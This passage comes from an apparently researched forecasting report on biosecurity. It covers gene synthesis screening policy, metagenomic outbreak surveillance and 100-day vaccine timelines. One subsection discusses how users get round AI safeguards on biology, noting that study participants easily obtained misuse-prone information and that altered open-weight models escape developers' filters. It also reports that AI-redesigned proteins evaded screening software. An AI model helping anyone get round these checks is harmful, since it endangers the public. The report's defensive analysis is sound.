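A law would last longer and could reach every seller. Bipartisan bills are before both houses of Congress. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every provider that sells to US customers to screen orders and undergo audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American synthetic DNA companies signed an open letter in favor of mandatory screening,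 according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies could easily support the rules because they wouldn't have to follow them. The DNA makers' support carries more weight because they would have to comply, though a law would also help those that already screen by removing their disadvantage against firms that don't.

In November 2026, when Congress had passed neither bill, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

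Outside the United States, the UK government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The proposed rules will have no force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also lists New Zealand among the places with their own initiatives. Hopkins suggests that US rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want US customers would have to meet them. This effect would be much stronger under a law that covered all US customers than under a policy that covered only grantees.

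| Place | Position | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued November 2026, in full force October 2027; bills pending | Suppliers that sell to federal grantees |
| European Union | Commission proposal of December 2025 | Nobody until it becomes law |
| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in 2024 | Nobody; companies may follow it voluntarily |

The survey's 0.4% estimate is based on the assumption that major economies require synthesis companies to carry out screening, whoever their customers are. None of the three has such a rule yet.

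### How much does screening catch?

A rule requiring every company to screen is only as effective as the screening software. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening tools varied widely in how well they detected AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and some missed a large share. After a software update, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work, according to computer predictions. Nobody made the proteins to test those predictions.

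That result partly supports the static-defense assumption and partly undermines it. AI had weakened a defense that had not changed. But the defenders found the problem and largely fixed it, and an update to screening software, unlike a vaccine, costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone who holds the software fixed until 2030 is assuming that nobody will update it again.

Still, the 97% rate comes from one test of one kind of sequence. The share of attackers that screening would stop also depends on how many companies screen, how well they check customers and what staff do when the software flags an order.

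Sentinel Bio, which funds work on pandemic prevention, sets out its targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second target refers only to companies that screen, meeting both targets would mean that about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order.

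Using 72% in a risk model as the share of attempts stopped would be a mistake, because companies differ enormously in size and attackers don't pick them at random. Because attackers can choose their provider, Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave them unsure which providers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it means nobody should publish the figures a forecaster would most like to have. Outside analysts may have to keep relying on expert opinion for this factor, however much testing NIST does.

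If people dedicated to the subject regard 80% coverage by 2030 as a victory, a forecaster should hesitate to assume complete coverage by then.

### What AI developers can and can't control

AI developers use several layers of safeguards. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and suspend the accounts of users who keep asking for help with biological weapons. Some also reserve their most capable biology tools for customers they have vetted. If someone finds a way around a filter, the company can change it for every user the same day.

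It is hard to tell how much protection AI safeguards give. In the study of computer-based biology tasks mentioned earlier, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. That is discouraging, but the figure is self-reported, and such information has many legitimate uses that a developer may not want to block. Safeguards have also changed since those models came out. The laboratory trial can't settle the question because the organizers had some of the filters switched off.

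More than 50 experts met in Washington in June 2025 to discuss the problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), they considered safeguards on models necessary but insufficient, because a malicious user can switch to other tools. They saw more promise in measures outside the model, such as screening.

The main alternative is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), people can use and adapt such models in private, outside any regulatory regime. Most of the layers just described then stop working, because the developer can't see requests to filter them and has no accounts to suspend. Refusal training carries over to the downloaded copy, but users can alter that copy, and the developer can't recall or repair it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training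 data is probably the most durable safeguard for an open model, but each developer has to choose to do it.

Safeguards on closed models therefore prevent misuse only of abilities that open models lack. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January 2027 and an open model matches it a year later. The closed model's safeguards matter a great deal during 2027. From 2028 on, they do almost nothing to prevent misuse of that ability, even if they never fail, because an attacker can use the open model.

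A year's delay may help a lot if defenders use it. They could update screening software, and the new US screening policy could come into full force. But forecasters can't treat the delay as a lasting reduction in risk. That would be the opposite of the usual static-defense error, because assuming that today's AI safeguards will stay as effective as they are now understates the risk, unless open-weight models stop improving or their developers adopt comparable protections.

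The survey assumed that the most capable models would all be closed. If open models are instead good enough by 2028 to make the AI safeguards worthless, the risk would be between 0.4% and 1.25%, depending on how much of the reduction came from screening. If screening and safeguards contributed equally and independently, each would cut the risk by about 43%, and screening alone would leave it at about 0.7%.

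Even that depends on mandatory screening across the major economies by 2028, which would require several legislatures to act quickly. If a forecaster starts with a 1.25% risk without either measure, ignores the AI safeguards, and gives such laws a one-in-three chance, the expected risk is about 1.1%. Partial progress would lower it further, for example if American suppliers screened all their customers because they had to screen some. But for the risk to fall to 0.4%, governments and AI companies would have to do much more than they had by the end of 2026.

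## How much earlier could metagenomic surveillance detect an outbreak?

If screening and AI safeguards fail and someone releases a pathogen, the death toll depends partly on how many people catch it before anyone notices. Today the first person to notice a new disease is often a doctor who sees several patients with the same unusual illness. Metagenomic surveillance could give an earlier warning. A forecast for 2030 that leaves it out assumes that health agencies will still rely on doctors to spot new outbreaks.

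### From sample to alarm

Staff collect sewage from treatment plants, wastewater from aircraft toilets, nasal swabs from travelers, or leftover specimens from patients. A laboratory breaks the DNA and RNA in each sample into short fragments, and a sequencing machine produces a string of genetic letters, called a read, for each fragment. Software then compares the reads with databases of known organisms.

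A sequencing read may match a known dangerous virus. It may also contain part of a known virus joined to something that doesn't belong there, which can be a sign of genetic engineering. The hardest case is a sequence that matches nothing in the databases. If its share of the reads grows exponentially from week to week, it may come from a new virus that is spreading. Jeff Kaufman co-leads SecureBio Detection, a group at the nonprofit SecureBio that was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until 2026. He said in a talk that the search for joined sequences is ready to use, but that the search for wholly unknown ones still needs a lot of research.

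PCR, the usual laboratory test for infections, uses probes that bind only to the genome of a pathogen chosen in advance. Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that PCR therefore often misses new pathogens. But once a laboratory knows what to look for, PCR is the quickest way to test for it on a large scale. Doctors can detect an outbreak without knowing in advance what to look for, but only if patients are sick enough to seek care and have symptoms that stand out from those of flu or a cold.

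### How many people are infected when the alarm sounds?

The usual measure of a surveillance system is the share of the monitored population that has caught the pathogen by the time of detection. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived an approximate formula for the number of infections at that point:

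Infections at detection ≈ d × R^g / p

Here d is the number of positive cases needed to raise an alarm, R is the number of people each infected person infects, p is the chance that the system tests any given infected person, and g is the delay before detection, measured in generations of infection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm requires three positive cases, the system tests 5% of infected people, each infects 2.5 others, and results take two generations. The system would then raise the alarm at about 3 × 2.5² / 0.05 = 375 infections. Testing twice as many people would lower this to 188, but cutting the delay to one generation would lower it to 150.

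Detection in wastewater depends on how much virus people shed into the sewers and how many reads the laboratory pays for. Most genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, so reads from any one human virus are rare. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how common 11 viruses were in the same places at the time. They estimate that in a week when 1% of people catch SARS-CoV-2, the virus accounts for between one read in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion, depending on the study. They attribute the gap to differences in sewer systems and laboratory methods.

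They then estimated what it would cost per year to monitor one site, if an alarm needs 100 reads from the virus:

| Virus and method | Detection by the time 1% have caught it | Detection by the time 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, sequencing everything | $52,000–141,000 | $141,000–5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, sequencing everything | $144,000–11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
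| SARS-CoV-2, after enrichment | $69,000–101,000 | $69,000–287,000 |

Norovirus is cheap to find because infected people shed so much of it into the sewers. Enrichment uses probes to pull out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. This makes SARS-CoV-2 far cheaper to find, but it may make the system worse at finding an unexpected virus. The lowest costs in the table are therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding a new virus.

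Sequencing ten times as much detects a virus after roughly a tenth as many infections. If infections double every 3.5 days, detection comes about 12 days earlier. Processing samples faster may be a cheaper way to gain time. Cutting the turnaround from 12 days to seven gains five days, which would otherwise take 2.7 times as much sequencing. More frequent sampling also helps, because a virus that becomes detectable just after a weekly collection goes unseen for another week.

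Sequencing has also become cheaper. Kaufman (2025), in *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, put the price at under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of what the group had estimated two years earlier. Some of that drop may mean that the earlier estimate was too high. Still, an eightfold drop in price would let a program with the same sequencing budget detect an outbreak three doublings earlier, so a forecast for 2030 that holds this defense at its 2025 level is hard to justify.

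### What the models predict

In 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory received a $3 million grant to expand its wastewater sequencing for a year. Kaufman estimated that the expanded system could typically flag a virus that sheds like influenza before about 2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. A reader objected that even 1% seemed very high and that doctors would surely have noticed by then. Kaufman agreed that it was high, but said the group was mainly looking for diseases that spread long before they cause distinctive symptoms. Without monitoring, most people might catch such a disease before anyone knew it existed. An alarm at 1% would come too late to stop the outbreak at its source but would leave some time to protect everyone else.

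Other estimates from the group are more optimistic because they assume more money or better samples. In the talk, Kaufman suggested that about $10 million a year could pay for a system that detects a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has caught it. In *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, Kaufman and Rice (2024) compared two systems that each cost about $1 million a year. For a virus that sheds like SARS-CoV-2, daily nasal swabs were about twice as sensitive as weekly wastewater samples. They warned readers not to take the results too seriously because they knew many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten.

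Grimm, who also worked at the Observatory, proposed a national program for the United States costing up to $100 million a year. Nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports, at $44 million, would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travelers had caught it. Testing wastewater from aircraft at six airports, at $10 million, would detect a different set of pathogens before 0.04% of travelers had caught them. These percentages refer to travelers, so a pathogen could already be much more common in the city where it started.

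All these estimates come from people who build or advocate such systems. Liu and colleagues at Harvard got less encouraging results. They simulated outbreaks one infection at a time, giving each infected person some chance of entering the detection system. They tested the model by predicting when each US state would find its first COVID-19 case, and the predictions were off by about a week on average.

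They then asked what would have happened if Wuhan had had a monitoring system before COVID-19 appeared. Routine testing of hospital patients would have found the outbreak at about 2,300 infections, only three days before Wuhan's doctors found it at 3,400. Wastewater monitoring would have found it later than the doctors did, at about 4,600 infections. Testing sick air travelers would not have helped either.

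The wastewater result depends on how many people each treatment plant serves, because a few infections are easier to detect in a small plant's sewage. Liu and colleagues assumed 650,000 people per plant in Wuhan. At plants serving fewer than 480,000 people, wastewater monitoring would have detected the outbreak before the doctors did, and the median plant worldwide serves only 30,000. But covering a city of 10 million with plants of that size would require sampling more than 300. The model also used the sensitivity of PCR tests for SARS-CoV-2, so detecting an unknown virus might take longer.

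Monitoring helped much more in their simulations of other diseases. Wastewater monitoring could have caught a polio outbreak when it was about half as large, and hospital monitoring could have found HIV 110 weeks sooner. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, a RAND study (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026), reached a compatible result with a different model. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks sooner than wearable sensors or symptom monitoring, but its advantage shrank when the disease spread quickly or when most infected people had symptoms. The model represented a deployed military population, which is closer to the population served by a small treatment plant than to that of Wuhan.

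Metagenomic surveillance therefore gains the most time on diseases that doctors are slow to detect. A forecaster should assume it would detect a pandemic like COVID-19 days earlier, but might assume a lead of months for a disease that spreads silently.

### Why 16 times fewer infections may not mean 16 times fewer deaths

Suppose that metagenomic surveillance detects an outbreak 14 days sooner than doctors would. That would be a good result, because *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission* reports a lead of at most 14 days over tests on patients, and that was for variants of a virus researchers already knew. If infections double every 3.5 days, they double four times in 14 days, so the earlier alarm would come when there were one-sixteenth as many infections, for example 1,000 instead of 16,000.

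Lives depend on when people act, which may be much later:

| What officials do | Infections when measures begin, early alarm | Infections when measures begin, late alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once on either alarm | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16 |
| Spend 10 days confirming the early alarm, but act at once on the doctors' report | 7,200 | 16,000 | 2.2 |
| Wait in both cases until hospitals fill up, at 64,000 infections | 64,000 | 64,000 | 1 |

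The middle row is plausible because the two alarms come with different evidence. Doctors who report a cluster can point to seriously ill patients, but a strange sequence in sewage doesn't show that anyone is sick. Liu and colleagues make a similar point in favor of hospital monitoring, which shows both that a pathogen exists and that it causes severe disease.

Even when officials act at once, deaths fall 16-fold only if their measures make the outbreak shrink. If the measures cut the reproduction number from 2.4 to 1.5, the virus still eventually infects about 58% of a large population in the simplest epidemic model, whether the measures begin at 1,000 infections or 16,000. The earlier alarm delays those infections and lets the 100-day vaccine development timeline start sooner.

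Better sensors would have done little for Britain in February 2020, when its governments already had a warning and failed to act on it.

### False alarms

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a false alarm that shows why confirmation can be slow. In 2025, a contractor sequencing US wastewater found pieces of SARS-CoV-2 alongside elements that looked synthetic, and reported that it couldn't rule out something malicious. Health officials received the contractor's report just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and didn't explain how the contractor had collected the samples. Experts took several days to determine that the sequence was a contaminant from the laboratory.

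A real signal can also mislead. In 2024, several US sites found H5 bird flu in wastewater, and health departments spent considerable resources looking for human cases. The virus turned out to come from milk processing plants and washing farm vehicles.

False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. If a national system raised ten false alarms a year and a real outbreak came along once every 20 years, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. Officials could not justify closing schools on those odds. Staff would first repeat the sequencing, test a second sample, check nearby wastewater plants and look for patients, and a real outbreak would keep growing while they did. BioWatch, a US program that has sampled city air for biological agents for over two decades, lost the trust of state and local officials partly because of false positives.

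The Center for Health Security worries even more that officials will do nothing because nobody has told them what an alarm means or who is allowed to act on it. It recommends sorting alarms into levels of concern, agreeing on actions for each level, and practicing the response beforehand. PulseNet, the US network that sequences bacteria from food poisoning cases, is a precedent. It introduced sequencing together with common methods and trained staff, and by one estimate it prevents 270,000 illnesses a year. But PulseNet looks for familiar bacteria, and local officials already know how to respond to contaminated food.

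AI may reduce the work of checking flagged reads. SecureBio (2026) reports that its software was flagging a growing number of reads for review, which threatened to overwhelm its staff. Frontier AI models now handle the clear-cut ones, cutting human reviewers' workload by about 80%. This is one of the few cases so far in which AI has reduced the labor needed to run a working pandemic defense.

### What operates in late 2026

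SecureBio and its academic partners run CASPER, a wastewater network that is the largest public metagenomic surveillance effort in the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. Each sample produced about a billion read pairs, and the results followed the same trends as PCR tests and clinical data for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

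By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in an area with more than a million people, but SecureBio says it doesn't know how many cases the network missed. The staff have also found mumps, including a strain that occurs only in a vaccine used abroad, probably shed by someone who had recently flown in. Measles and mumps are both known viruses, so these detections show that the method can find rare viruses but not that it can recognize an unfamiliar one.

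The network's fastest result so far took seven days from collecting a sample to notifying a local health department. SecureBio thinks it could cut this to five days, and eventually to three with much more investment. It also runs a program in Boston that had collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs by March 2026.

Much of the CASPER network's money comes from philanthropy. The Nucleic Acid Observatory lists Open Philanthropy as its main funder, and other CASPER laboratories rely on private donors, a medical school and the National Science Foundation. A few funders could therefore expand the network quickly or close much of it.

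The US government has a much larger supply of samples but mostly searches them for known pathogens. Its Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance program collects nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at US airports, and CDC (2026) announced in January that more than a million people had taken part. MLO's *CDC's TGS program reaches volunteer milestone* (2026) lists the early detection of a new influenza subgroup among its recent results. But the program uses PCR and similar targeted tests, according to SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*. Sequencing everything in the same swabs would extend the search to unknown viruses without recruiting more volunteers.

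Outbreaks may be detected earlier under Biothreat Radar, a proposed federal system that would aim to detect new pathogens within 24 hours. CDC's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included money to develop and deploy it, including metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. R&D World reported that a House committee approved funds for such radars in a bill that passed 34 to 28 on party lines. The Senate had yet to write its own version.

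Meanwhile, older programs are short of money. The Center for Health Security (2026) wants Congress to restore genomic surveillance funding to about $360 million a year, a level that had supported some 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. In May, the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported that money for the national wastewater system would run out without a new appropriation. A country could therefore adopt a better detection method while losing many of the sites where it collects samples.

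In August 2025, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) began a program to develop wastewater methods for detecting pandemic threats early, funded by the Cabinet Office's biosecurity portfolio. The Center for Health Security calls mSCAPE, a British metagenomics program, a promising advance. Both programs are still some way from providing a national warning system.

Forecasters have to combine the chance that a system exists with the chance that people use it well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the United States has a working national system by 2030 and a 40% chance that officials would act on its alarm within days. If such a response halved deaths, the system would cut expected deaths by only 10%, and the inflation ratio from surveillance alone would be about 1.1.

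### Where an outbreak starts and how fast it grows

Most of these programs monitor people in rich countries. An outbreak that starts elsewhere may grow for weeks before an infected traveler reaches a monitored airport or city. Kaufman said that sampling large American cities with many international connections helps but is not enough.

Aircraft wastewater is a promising way to extend coverage because it contains waste from people who have just been abroad. It also has less bacterial material from sewers to obscure the viruses. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) reports a study with the CDC and the company Ginkgo in which human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads than in city sewage. But access is harder to arrange for aircraft than for treatment plants, and the samples exclude people who never fly.

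Local monitoring would be better. *Wastewater Metagenomic Surveillance Reveals Socioeconomic Patterns of Pathogen Diversity and Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that sequencing Nairobi's wastewater detected bacteria that cause cholera and tuberculosis, which shows the method can work in a poorer country. A permanent warning system would need yearly funding, quick deliveries of laboratory supplies and a health agency able to respond. Wastewater monitoring also misses homes without sewers. Liu and colleagues assume that even in the United States, about a fifth of people are not connected to a central system.

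The faster an outbreak spreads, the less time metagenomic surveillance gains, wherever it is used. Over a seven-day turnaround, infections that double weekly grow twofold, while infections that double every two days grow 11-fold. Detecting an outbreak at one sixteenth of the size it would otherwise have reached gains 28 days in the slower outbreak but only eight in the faster one. If an outbreak begins in several places at once, detecting it in one still gives a warning, but health workers then have to trace contacts in all of them.

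If an alarm goes off when 1% of the population has been infected and infections double every month, it takes about five and a half months to reach half the population, ignoring any slowdown along the way. If infections double every 3.5 days, it takes about 20 days, which is long enough to close schools and hand out masks, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

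## Could a vaccine arrive in 100 days, and how many deaths would that prevent?

An early alarm saves more lives if a vaccine soon follows. No leading regulator authorized a COVID-19 vaccine until 307 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. The 100 Days Mission aims to cut that wait by two thirds.

### What the goal covers

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccine development, proposed the 100-day target for vaccines in 2021. A few months later, the pandemic preparedness partnership, an independent group advising the UK, which then led the G7, extended the target to tests and treatments. Its report, *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021), counts the 100 days from when WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern. It aims for the world to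 have approved rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and vaccines "ready to be produced at scale" by day 100.

A vaccine can therefore meet the goal before anyone outside a clinical trial has received a dose. In the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, the former head of the US infectious disease institute thought researchers could probably show that a vaccine works within 100 days, but doubted that factories could make enough for everyone by then. People also have to accept the vaccine. Heidi Larson, who studies vaccine confidence, says in LSHTM's *The 100 Days Mission* that many people hesitated over COVID-19 vaccines because they thought developers had moved too fast. A vaccine made in a third of the time might worry them more.

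The starting date also matters. CEPI originally counted from the day scientists sequence the pathogen's genome. For COVID-19 that was January 11, 2020, when the sequence became public, so day 100 was April 20. Counting from WHO's emergency declaration on January 30 moves day 100 to May 9. Neither count includes the time a virus spreads before anyone recognizes it.

### Where the time goes

Vaccine development normally takes 8 to 14 years, according to *Rapid development and deployment of high‐volume vaccines for pandemic response*. The COVID-19 vaccines that CEPI studied took between 326 and 706 days from the publication of the genome. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) breaks that time into steps and estimates how far each could shrink:

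| Step | COVID-19 vaccines | If every developer used the best existing methods | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a candidate and test it before human trials | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| Early trials of safety, dose and immune response | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| Efficacy trial, to see whether the vaccine prevents disease | About 16 weeks | About 15 weeks | Results come after approval |
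| Regulatory review | About 5 weeks | About 3 weeks | About 1 week |

The best existing methods would bring the total to about 250 to 300 days. An efficacy trial alone takes more than 100 days, so the plan requires regulators to change their rules of evidence and approve a vaccine once trials show that it produces a good immune response. People at the highest risk would get it first, while researchers kept collecting evidence of whether it prevented disease. Russia, India and China approved some COVID-19 vaccines on such data, without evident harm according to CEPI, but no regulator that WHO classes as stringent did so.

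The rest of the saving depends on work done before an outbreak. Fewer than 30 virus families are known to cause disease in humans. For the most threatening families, CEPI wants researchers to develop a prototype vaccine against one member and test it in people. If a related virus then appeared, they would replace the prototype's antigen, the part the immune system learns to recognize, with one from the new virus.

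These vaccines would use platforms, which are production methods that stay nearly the same from one vaccine to the next. Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the best known. With a familiar platform, a developer can reuse safety data, factory procedures and quality tests, and a regulator has less to examine. But *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* warns that mRNA can't address every pathogen, so the world needs several platforms, each with factories that can switch to a new vaccine within days or weeks. The world also needs hospitals and laboratories with trial procedures agreed in advance.

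### What AI could shorten

Better AI would save little time designing a vaccine against a familiar kind of virus, because design is already quick. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), so instant design would have brought it forward by a day and a half. AI could help more with a virus from an unfamiliar family, where researchers might have to make and test many antigens before finding a good one. AI that suggested the right one early could save weeks.

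Some later steps depend on how quickly the human body responds. A full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to develop, and some vaccines need a second dose several weeks after the first. AI might find an earlier sign in the blood that predicts protection. In 2022 CEPI thought gaps in knowledge of the immune system limited this work more than computing did. AI has improved greatly since then, but researchers would still have to check any sign it found against samples from vaccinated people, preferably before the next outbreak.

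An efficacy trial has to continue until enough participants catch the disease. AI can forecast where cases will rise so that researchers can recruit there, but CEPI expected better forecasting and recruitment together to save only about a week. AI could also prepare and check the documents regulators need. If that eliminated the review time, it would save five weeks compared with COVID-19 but only one week of the 100-day plan. Making doses, testing their quality and vaccinating people is mostly physical work.

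AI may contribute most before an outbreak, if it helps researchers build prototype vaccines for more virus families. Someone would still have to pay for trials of vaccines against diseases that may never appear.

### The fastest responses since COVID-19

*Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* (Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda in 2024, health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within 10 days. During that year's mpox emergency, regulators authorized a vaccine for children within 100 days. Both vaccines already existed. The Marburg vaccine was in storage, and regulators had already approved the mpox vaccine for adults.

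A harder test began in May 2026, when Bundibugyo virus caused an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The virus is a relative of the one that caused the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. It had no approved vaccine, and only limited laboratory data supported the candidates. However, scientists had worked on vaccines against its relatives for more than a decade.

WHO declared the Bundibugyo emergency on May 17. Once the Serum Institute of India had the materials, it made doses for the first trial in two weeks. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the first volunteers received a vaccine 80 days after WHO heard of the first case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic. That was about 68 days after the declaration, twice as long as the 100-day plan allows for this stage.

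On day 100 the two leading candidate vaccines were still in early trials. The first of them entered an efficacy trial on November 30, day 197 (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). By then the outbreak was the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, with 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026). About 2,500 of those deaths came after mid-September, when the toll was just over 3,500 (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026).

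The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses, but nobody yet knows whether the vaccine works, so the delay was not mainly in design or production. CEPI describes laboratories that had survivors' blood samples and the means to analyze them, but lost time arranging transport and cross-border agreements. Researchers also lacked a rapid way to measure immune responses to this virus. The outbreak is in a conflict zone with weak health services, which makes trials harder than in a rich country at peace.

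The 100-day count also started late. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus had been circulating since mid-February, according to The Independent Panel, a group that monitors pandemic preparedness. A vaccine that arrived on day 100 would have come more than six months after the outbreak began.

### What 100 days would have been worth in 2020

In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated how many deaths earlier vaccines would have prevented during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their model tracks how many people in each country are susceptible, infected, recovered or protected by a vaccine. They fitted it to 180 countries and territories by varying how easily the virus spread over time until the model reproduced each place's excess deaths. They excluded China because the epidemic began there and its huge population would have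 strongly influenced the total.

The next simulation starts vaccination on April 20, 2020. Every country's campaign begins 232 days earlier than it really did but goes at its actual pace, and restrictions stay as they were. As a result, 8.33 million fewer people die by the end of 2021, which is 57% of the excess deaths in that period.

More than half of the lives saved, 4.80 million, are in lower-middle-income countries. Many of these countries had vaccinated few people before the Delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries account for only 1.33 million, because the actual vaccine rollout had already prevented about 8 million deaths there.

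Governments with an early vaccine would probably have lifted restrictions sooner, so Barnsley and colleagues also modeled that. In one version, high-income countries remove all restrictions over two months once 80% of adults have had the vaccine, and other countries do so once 80% of people over 60 have. Another version reopens schools first and removes the remaining restrictions over six months. They also modeled a world where there were no dose shortages and every country's health system could vaccinate at least 40% of its people within a year.

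| Vaccination from April 20, 2020 | Deaths averted | Share of excess deaths | Deaths with the real vaccine dates ÷ deaths with earlier vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions as they were | 8.33 million | 57% | 2.3 |
| Schools reopen first, other restrictions end over six months | 7.12 million | 49% | 2.0 |
| Restrictions end over two months | 5.76 million | 39% | 1.7 |
| Better manufacturing and health systems, restrictions as they were | 11.01 million | 75% | 4.1 |
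| Better manufacturing and health systems, restrictions end over two months | 9.20 million | 63% | 2.7 |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the inflation ratio for a forecaster who projected this pandemic using the real vaccine dates even though the faster ones were certain. Barnsley and colleagues consider the 11.01 million figure unlikely, because countries with so much vaccine would not have kept their restrictions for as long.

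Lifting restrictions sooner leads to more deaths in the model but also has large benefits. In the two-month version without better manufacturing, the average country spends 70 fewer days under restrictions. A government might reasonably choose that over the largest possible reduction in deaths, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that governments will use a faster vaccine only to reduce deaths.

CEPI, which leads the vaccine part of the mission, funded the study, and one of the study's senior researchers sits unpaid on CEPI's scientific advisory board. The researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. The funding matters less than the study's assumption that the mission succeeds. The study estimates what success would have been worth but doesn't estimate how likely it was.

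The main scenario is more generous than the mission in three ways. Vaccination begins on the day when, under CEPI's goal, a vaccine would only be ready for its first authorization. It then proceeds as fast as the real campaign did, even though manufacturers spent much of 2020 expanding production before that campaign began. CEPI's plan would also offer the vaccine only to people at high risk at first. The published range for the 8.33 million estimate, 7.70 to 8.68 million, covers uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about these assumptions or how people would have behaved. Earlier vaccination might also have changed which variants evolved, for better or worse.

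Even if the mission succeeds, the ratio of 2.3 is too high for a forecast that runs from 2026 to 2030, because it compares a 100-day vaccine with the speed of 2020, and vaccine development has improved since then. If the world could already produce a vaccine for a new disease in about 215 days, reaching 100 days would save 115 days, about half of the 232 in the model.

### Why the benefit depends on slowing the virus

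Melanie Saville of CEPI told Healio (2022) that COVID-19 had killed about 200,000 people by day 100, compared with 1.6 million by the time regulators authorized the first vaccine. If about 0.9% of infected people died, as Report 9 assumed for Britain, 200,000 deaths would mean about 22 million infections, or 0.3% of the world's population. The true number of infections was probably several times higher, because official counts missed many deaths and most countries have younger populations than Britain. Even so, nearly everyone could have benefited from a vaccine in April 2020.

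That was possible because lockdowns and changes in behavior had slowed the virus. Without them, infections might have gone on doubling every five days or so. There are 20 doublings of that length in 100 days, which multiply infections about a million times. The table starts with 1,000 infections when the clock starts and ignores the slowdown that comes as a virus runs out of people to infect:

| Doubling time | Infections after 100 days | Infections after 200 days |
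|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 billion | Everyone the virus can reach |
| 7 days | 20 million | Everyone the virus can reach |
| 10 days | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 20 days | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 30 days | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If 1,000 people were infected at the start of the 100 days and infections doubled every five days, they would reach a billion on day 100 and half of humanity about ten days later. The epidemic would peak before the vaccine could protect many people, since even the first recipients need two or three weeks to develop a full immune response. With 10,000 infections at the start, the peak would come before day 100. Measures that lengthened the doubling time to 20 days would leave about 30,000 times fewer infections on day 100.

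A rough way to estimate a vaccine's benefit is to multiply the share of deaths still to come by the share of people who get the vaccine in time and by its effectiveness against death. If 80% of the deaths are still to come, 60% of people get the vaccine in time and it is 90% effective, it prevents about 43% of all the deaths. If only 10% of the deaths are still to come, the same vaccine prevents about 5%. (These figures leave out the benefit to other people when vaccination slows transmission.)

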